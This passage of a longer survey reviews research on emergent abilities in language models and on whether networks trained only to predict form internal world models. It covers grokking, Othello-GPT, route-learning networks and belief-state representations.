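| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column seems to rise suddenly. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero, which would hide its partial skill.

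The same reasoning applies to GPT-3. If a sum has three digits and errors are independent (a simplification), scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for whole answers correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% for single digits. The last increase is also between models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, with none tested in between. The improvement is still large, but it no longer looks abrupt.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth, and larger test sets showed that even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also made ordinary image networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

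Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced by this argument in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so partial credit may reward something other than arithmetic. They also point out that the meta-analysis used a strict cutoff, an "emergence score" of 100, while four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

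Other researchers looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all scored no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same threshold appeared when the team measured the probability that each model gave to the correct option. Scores rose gradually after that, so the start of the improvement was more sudden than the improvement itself.

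*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides overlooked the role of chance in training. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, identical except for their random seeds, to add numbers, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Suppose failed runs score 0%, successful ones score 90%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The average score rises smoothly from 27% to 63%, but if someone trains only one model per size, the most likely set of scores is 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

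They found a similar split on MMLU among 80 partly reset copies of a small language model. The copies that failed could not produce a valid multiple-choice answer, so some jumps in MMLU scores may reflect learning the answer format more than learning the subjects.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. But pooling so many different models could blur jumps that occur at different model sizes.

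By 2026 the dispute had become less two-sided. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps created by the metric, transitions that depend on the system's finite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. The way models were scored explains many, but not all, of the jumps reported in 2022. Even a jump that appears under every metric shows only a change in behaviour, so finding a mechanism requires examining the model's internals.

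### Transitions during training

The clearest case is *grokking*, in which a small network learns its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a transformer that learns addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours.

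The network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 correspond to angles of 270° and 150°. These add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total, so 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1. With 113 numbers, a single rotation would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, so the network combines several rotations with different step sizes, which give high scores to different wrong answers.

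During training, the network first memorises the examples, then gradually builds the rotation circuit, and finally loses the memorised answers through *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the researchers removed everything except the circuit to see how well it worked alone. Test accuracy became perfect only in the last phase, after the circuit had formed. A gradual internal change therefore explains the jump in accuracy.

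Varma and colleagues explain grokking as competition between memorising and generalising solutions. Barez and colleagues note that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking," in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples, but they caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to training large language models.

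*Induction heads* are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After "A B C A B," they look back to the first "A B" and predict "C." One head records at each position which token came before, and a second uses that record to find the earlier match. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues built the first head's function into the architecture. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the mechanism produces the ability. In a controlled setting, however, Singh and colleagues found that many heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

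*Singular learning theory* starts from the fact that many weight settings give a network the same behaviour. Its *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly the range of nearly optimal weights shrinks as we lower the limit on the loss. In a network with one weight, w, and a loss of w², lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the largest allowed weight from 0.1 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, the largest allowed weight shrinks only from 0.32 to 0.1. The range is proportional to the limit raised to the power λ, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A solution with a lower λ tolerates more variation in its weights and is in effect simpler.

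The theory predicts transitions because Bayesian learning trades off accuracy against simplicity. With n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly n × loss + λ ln n. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30. The simple solution has the lower value at 1,000 examples (179 against 307), but above about 20,000 the complex one does (10,345 against 11,115 at 100,000).

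Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this formula is only a guide. Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates of λ in transformers change at the same points in training as known stages of development. According to Barez and colleagues, such matches were found by analyzing completed runs, and nobody has yet predicted a transition this way. We also can't tell from a change in λ which mechanism formed.

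*Percolation models* show how gradual learning can have sudden effects. If we add random links between a huge number of points, every cluster remains tiny until the points have one link each on average. At 1.1 links, the largest cluster contains 18% of the points, and at 1.5 it contains 58%, though no single link is responsible for the growth. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana et al., 2024) applies this to transformers learning an artificial language, where the links connect objects to their properties. The model predicts how the point of sudden improvement moves when the data change. But the links represent what the network has learned rather than connections in its weights, so the model explains the shape of the learning curve without identifying a circuit.

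### The demand for an internal mechanism

Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither smooth nor abrupt curves can settle whether an ability is emergent. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
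3. **Compression.** The system uses compressed internal representations to work better.
4. **Novel bases.** It discovers a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalisation.** What it learns on one task helps it solve different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In *knowledge-out* emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure, as when atoms form a crystal. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the structure comes from a complex environment, as in brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts every weight using a vast amount of human text, so a model's impressive behaviour may reflect that text. They therefore call the behaviour emergent only if coarse-grained variables inside the network explain it and screen off the individual weights. They add that a program may start working only when its last piece is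 in place, so its improvement is sudden but not emergent.

That is a good reply to anyone who infers emergence from a sudden gain in ability. Their suggestion that we would hardly call an ability emergent if the network was trained to have it is weaker. The addition network's training data specified the answers but not the method, and nobody programmed the rotation. The network also does well on their main test, because the total angle determines the answer regardless of which pair of numbers produced it.

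They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive than most of the evidence on scaling. It concerns *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. Double descent alone is weak evidence of emergence, since it also occurs in simple regression. But Guth and Ménard found that at the peak in test error, the statistics of an image network's weights changed from exponential to scale-free. This suggests an internal reorganisation, though it doesn't identify the new variables.

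One possible example of emergence in language models comes from BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that attention heads linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, formed during a brief period of training. BERT then became able to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When the team penalised attention between related words, this ability did not develop.

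This is stronger evidence than a curve, but the penalty blocks useful information as well as one particular mechanism, so some loss of grammatical ability is unsurprising. Briefly suppressing the heads at the start of training even improved the model later, which Chen and colleagues attribute to competition with another strategy. The study also followed only one size of model through training, so it doesn't show what happens as models get larger.

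Krakauer and colleagues regard Othello-GPT, a network that tracks a game board, as a possible case of compression. Berti and colleagues adopt Krakauer's standard and conclude that most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested against it.

### Emergent intelligence and the mathematics of 2026

In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues also wrote that emergent *intelligence* was still unproven in language models. They define it as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, and associate it with doing "more with less." They see a gifted mathematician as an analogy-maker who explains many things with a few ideas, rather than as a vast collection of calculators.

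Language models have since produced major new mathematics. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses an AI-found counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, which Terence Tao noted was quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude was far ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

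These models cannot have memorised answers that nobody had. They are also hard to compare to calculators, which apply procedures that someone has already worked out. If brute force was not enough, something in the system must have narrowed the search very effectively.

But the results don't show that this something is compact. A network could reach a new proof through a few reusable abstractions, or through very many narrow heuristics combined with a checker that rejects failures. The length of the proof doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the output and not the computation that produced it. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), used computer checks to confirm two versions of the proof. The original runs to 17 million lines of code and also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis, while a version posted five days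 later has 76,000 lines. To find out whether Claude used compact internal variables, researchers would have to reverse-engineer how it does mathematics, as Nanda and colleagues did for a network trained on modular addition.

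## Do networks trained only to predict form world models?

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token accurately. Some researchers think that very good predictions require an internal model of whatever produced the text, while others think a long list of surface patterns is enough. Most tests use small networks trained on games, street routes or orbits, because researchers know the true state of these worlds at every step.

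The term "world model" is still ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. For claims about a network's internals, the useful sense is the narrower one, which requires the network to track its environment and use what it tracks.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence for a world model comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

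| Evidence | What researchers check | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The network predicts well | It may not track the state at all |
| Reading | A probe can read the state from the activations | The network may not use it |
| Control | Changing the encoded state changes the output as it should | The state may serve only the training task |
| Transfer | The network does well on new tasks in the same world | The new tasks may be too similar to the old one |

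Accurate prediction is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a program that picks columns at random would have a better than 99% chance of making a legal move in a typical position, even though it keeps no record of the game.

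### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of the squares played, never the rules or the board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because another version trained only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

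The team then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong at the best depth, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, versus 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not simply recalling familiar positions.

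One remaining worry was that the more complex probe computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by showing that the network encodes the board linearly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" on the next turn, so no single direction can represent "black" on every turn. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports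 that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network.

### The bag-of-heuristics objection

These results show that the network represents the board state and uses it, but not how it computes that state. The first complication came from Nanda and colleagues, who found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This shouldn't happen if the network always derives the moves from the board. They suggested that it also has shortcuts for late positions, when most empty squares are legal anyway. Altering the represented board state still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network doesn't rely on shortcuts alone.

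In 2024, Lin and colleagues traced Othello-GPT's computation to individual neurons and found many local rules. One example, from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule can be wrong, for instance when A4 captures only along a diagonal, so other rules presumably have to correct it. On this reading, Othello-GPT is a "bag of heuristics," a large collection of rules for small parts of the board, and has no general procedure for updating the board.

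Singh and colleagues tested how well such rules describe the network by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off neurons whose rules identified a square as legal along one particular line. For squares outside the centre of the board, the network's probability for the square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where it was legal along that line, compared with 8% where it was legal along a different line. This suggests that the rules capture part of the mechanism, but not all of it. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that track changes of ownership from turn to turn and don't follow rules of this kind.

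A network can update its world model with a bag of heuristics and still have a world model, though the objection is sometimes presented as a refutation of one. Similarly, a program that updated a board with a thousand special cases instead of one loop would still represent the board. But a bag of heuristics does weaken the hope of finding a short explanation of the network, and probably also the hope that the network would adapt easily to a larger board.

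### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can predict well, and its internal state can be read successfully, even when its world model is faulty. They took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east." One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed after randomly altering street lengths, and a third on random walks.

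The new tests use the idea behind causal states. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination allow exactly the same continuations, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. The *compression* score measures how often it does. The *distinction* score below covers continuations that are possible from one place but not another, and measures the share that the network correctly identifies as such.

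| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes produced valid trips 99% of the time. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced this to 69%.

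They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

The random-walk network still handled detours very well, so an incoherent map doesn't always mean poor navigation. Its compression score of 0.50 may also make it look worse than it is, because the metric is all-or-nothing and can hide partial skill. A pair of routes fails if the test finds even one continuation that the network allows after one route but not the other.

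Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed immediately when forced off course. Random play reaches many unusual positions that rarely occur in expert play. A network trained only on expert games or sensible routes can predict its training data without learning much about other situations.

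### From orbits to forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested transfer directly. Its *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes a network on a small new dataset whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then examines how the network generalises to new cases. If the network has learned the state, its answers to new cases should depend on that state.

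A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's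 law every time.

The force on a small planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. This doesn't explain why the network failed the solar-system test, because the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the mass no longer mattered.

They also tested a transformer pretrained on Othello by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning the model on 100 examples at a time. The model should then give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on this, no better than an untrained transformer (0.71). It was also worse than the untrained one at giving different boards different labels, especially when the boards had the same legal moves. Training had apparently taught it to treat boards alike when its task didn't require telling them apart.

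The same paper also contains evidence that pretraining taught the network a good deal about the board, even if the network didn't group games by their boards by default. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the one without pretraining 75%.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received as input.

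With 100 past positions, the network learned ellipses. Linear probes read the dimensions of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was encoded better than the orbit, with an R² of about 0.999. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 9 to 10. Without a force it would reach 11 next, so if it reaches only 10.9, the force can be inferred from the missing 0.1. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network that predicts well from two positions can hardly avoid computing something equivalent. The probes also show only that the force can be read from the network, not that the network could use it for a new task.

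The reply shows that a network can fail to learn Newton's laws and still learn more than tricks. The long-context network predicted orbits more accurately than the short-context one, and an ellipse is a good model of an orbit, although it doesn't help with problems about forces.

### Agents that must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever the agent's design or training.

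The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can reach any state from any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state are fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

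The model can then be extracted from the agent's choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability. We offer the agent two goals, that the door opens on at most k of 100 pushes or that it opens on more than k, and its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, the probability is about 0.3. For a true probability P, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

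√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. For an agent that succeeds half as often, the limit at 51 steps is still 0.14. Long-term competence therefore requires an accurate model even if the agent often fails. But an agent that is optimized only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract the probabilities from its choices.

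In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted model was still fairly accurate, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

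The theorem doesn't specify how the agent stores the model or whether the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the conditions, as would a good enough bag of heuristics. The proof also starts from a given list of states, so it doesn't identify which description of the world researchers should look for inside a network. The theorem applies to a language model only once someone gives that model goals and actions.

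### A matter of kind or of degree?

The networks in these studies fall between a lookup table and a compact general rule. They differ in degree in how many distinctions between states they keep, how consistently those states control their behaviour, and how far from the training data this continues to work. They also differ in how many separate rules produce the state, but that affects how hard a network is to explain more than whether it has a world model.

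Small networks can share a mechanism between situations. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained transformers with about 4,000 parameters on three sets of symbols. In each set, two clues pointed to a common cause, with different reliability. If each clue is right 80% of the time and both agree, the probability of the cause they indicate is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. For one set, the networks never received training on inferring the cause from both clues. They still did far better than chance there, though less well than on familiar cases. Altering the internal estimate of the cause changed later predictions in the way probability theory requires. (Related work studies the geometry of such belief states.)

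Large models are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of the states they should track. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle for three people but scored only 0.21 on compression, often treating equivalent sets of clues differently. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, but were not told that these ten values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor.

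These experiments are small, and newer models outperform the ones tested. The force test also measures whether a model can recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, which is harder than applying the law when asked. A model could fail the test and still calculate orbits correctly from Newton's equations.

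## What must a world model keep, and what can it discard?

A network that gives directions has to track the current intersection, but it can ignore the colour of the buildings. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask more generally which facts about an environment make a difference to an agent that acts in it and observes the results. Their practical aim is to help people who test AI agents in simulated worlds, where every unnecessary detail uses computing power.

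### Worlds an agent cannot tell apart

The paper's title refers to the "brain in a vat," a thought experiment in which a computer reads a brain's outgoing signals and feeds the brain plausible sensations. If the sensations always respond to the signals as they would in the real world, the brain cannot detect the computer. Everything that matters to an agent is therefore in its *interface*, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions.

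Rosas and colleagues define a *world model* as any process with internal states that reproduces the interface and meets two conditions. First, the present state and action must determine the probabilities of the next outcome, so that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Second, future actions must not affect past states. The definition covers a physical simulation, an agent's own beliefs, and even a log of everything that has happened so far. Many world models share the same interface, and no agent, however intelligent, could tell them apart.

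Their example is a robot handling a deck of cards. In a four-card version, the deck has two red and two black cards, and the robot can see only the colour of the top one. At each step it either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, then looks at the new top card. A full simulation must distinguish all 24 possible orders. But the robot can't tell the two red cards apart, or the two black ones, so a simulation that tracks only the sequence of colours gives it exactly the same experience with six states.

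### Merging states, and negative probabilities

Computer scientists call this kind of merging *bisimulation*. Two states can share a group if, for every action, they have the same probability of each outcome and of each next group. This extends strong lumpability to worlds with actions. For a deck of six red and seven black cards, merging the orders that share a colour sequence reduces 6.2 billion orders to 1,716 groups.

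Merging doesn't always produce the smallest model, because a state can be redundant without being equivalent to any other single state. Suppose an agent receives a series of boxes, each with a left and a right compartment. Each box's label shows which compartments hold a ball, and the agent can open only one compartment before the next box arrives with a random label.

| Label | Chance of a ball on the left | Chance of a ball on the right |
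|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

No two rows match, so we can't merge any of the four states. But the last row, "both," equals "left only" plus "right only" minus "neither." A model with three states can therefore make every prediction correctly if it can describe "both" as 100% "left only," 100% "right only" and −100% "neither."

Efficient algorithms can always remove all redundancy of this kind from models that allow negative weights. For ordinary models, Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest one. But negative weights make the states lose their meaning. A simulation can't pick a state with a probability of −100%, and there is no sensible answer to the question of which situation the world is in. The smallest model may therefore be impossible to interpret.

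### Models made of beliefs

Both simulations of the deck use facts that the robot doesn't have. To plan its actions, the robot needs a model whose state it can work out from its own history. If it sees red, moves that card to the bottom and sees red again, it can infer that the other two cards are black. It can be in 11 states of knowledge: one before it has seen any card, two after one card, two after two cards of different colours, and six in which it knows the whole colour sequence. Predicting the deck therefore takes more states than the six used to simulate it.

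Two histories belong in the same state if they give the same predictions for every possible course of action. Grouping histories this way extends causal states to agents that act, and produces a model called the *epsilon-transducer*. Rosas and colleagues prove that any model whose states contain only information from the past becomes the epsilon-transducer once all its equivalent states are merged. It is therefore the smallest ordinary model that an agent could keep up to date. It also limits what the agent can learn, so the robot could never learn from experience *which* red card is on top. An ideal predictor has to keep the distinctions in the epsilon-transducer and can discard all others.

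### Looking forward and looking back

Researchers can use belief models to study what an agent can learn about the future and how it stores that information, which the paper calls *forward interpretability*. In *reverse interpretability*, they start from a bad outcome and look for the earlier states and actions that led to it. A tester might use this to find out when an accident became likely.

A world model can run backwards only if each state and the action that led to it determine the previous state. A shuffle leaves no trace of the order before it, but if the robot's second action were to move the bottom card to the top, both of its actions could be undone exactly. When a model can't run backwards, a tester can still calculate how likely each starting state was, given everything that happened afterwards.

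The best model for prediction can be a poor one for tracing causes, because it merges different histories once their differences no longer affect the future. A tester therefore has to keep some detail that an ideal predictor would discard.

### Updating a belief

A *hidden Markov process* moves at random between states that can't be observed directly and produces a visible token at each step. An observer can keep a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

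The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version used in the first transformer experiment on belief states, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces a token. State 1 produces A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 produces mostly B, and state 3 mostly C, with the same probabilities.

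Before seeing any token, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is B, the observer allows for a possible move, multiplies by the chance of B in each state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
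| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 1 |
| Chance of producing B | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.075 | |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| Belief after A, then B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1 |

In general, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each token. If η is the row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of chances of moving from one state to another while producing token x, the new belief is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

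### A fractal in the residual stream

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and token A moves it towards the corner for state 1. The points reached by all possible sequences of Mess3 tokens form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, because each token maps the whole pattern onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself.

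Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that this fractal would appear inside a network trained only to predict the next token. They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to map its final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the beliefs of an ideal observer. A two-dimensional projection of the residual stream reproduced the fractal, even though the training data never included the hidden states.

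A regression on 64 numbers can fit well by chance, so the team ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern was absent before training and sharpened gradually during it.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. Its next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, and no two beliefs give the same probabilities. A network that computed only the next-token probabilities would therefore contain the same fractal.

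A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next token. A network that kept only those predictions would represent these states as the same point. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

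Keeping these distinctions can help the network predict later bits. After the first random bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the bit after that depends on both, so a predictor that didn't retain the first could do no better than chance. For a recurrent network, which carries a single state from one token to the next, this argument proves that the best predictor must keep everything relevant to the future. The argument is weaker for transformers, which can access earlier tokens, so the result was harder to foresee.

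The theory also didn't guarantee that the representation would be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. In the trained network, they could find the beliefs for this task only by combining all the layers. The last layer is needed only for next-token prediction, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction. A researcher who probed one layer might wrongly conclude that the network didn't represent the beliefs.

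The study didn't alter the represented beliefs to see whether the predictions would change, and it didn't look for the mechanism that updates them.

### Splitting the world into parts

Representing a belief about n hidden states takes n − 1 numbers, which quickly becomes too many as n grows. For Othello-GPT, the moves determine the board, so the belief state is just the board. But there are far more possible boards than dimensions in the residual stream, so the network can't give each board its own dimension.

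One solution is to keep a separate belief about each part of the world. Two hidden coins have four combinations, so a joint belief takes three numbers. If the coins are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each coin.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks find this solution. At each step, they combined the outputs of five independent processes into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data showed that a token had parts. Each process has a three-dimensional internal state, and the belief about it varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

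Capturing 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint belief would have needed 135 by the same measure. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so changing one hardly affects the others. The result was similar in a network with a 480-dimensional residual stream, even though it had more than enough room for the joint belief. Networks also separated processes that influenced one another, as long as no correlation remained between them once the observed tokens were taken into account.

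Three of the five processes were versions of Mess3. The other two belong to a more general class whose internal states don't have to be ordinary probabilities, and the network represented those states as well. This is a potential problem for interpretability, because a trained network may use compact states that don't correspond to any list of possible situations, which Rosas and colleagues consider uninterpretable.

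Keeping a separate belief about each part of the world loses information when the parts are correlated. Suppose a signal reports the values of two hidden bits, but half the time it is random noise. If it reports "1, 1," each bit has a 75% chance of being 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 56% chance that both bits are 1, but the correct answer is 62.5%, because a genuine signal is right about both bits at once.

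Shai and colleagues added this kind of noise to their five processes. At every noise level, the networks' representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made the predictions less accurate than they could have been. The representations stayed at that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly spread into more dimensions, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

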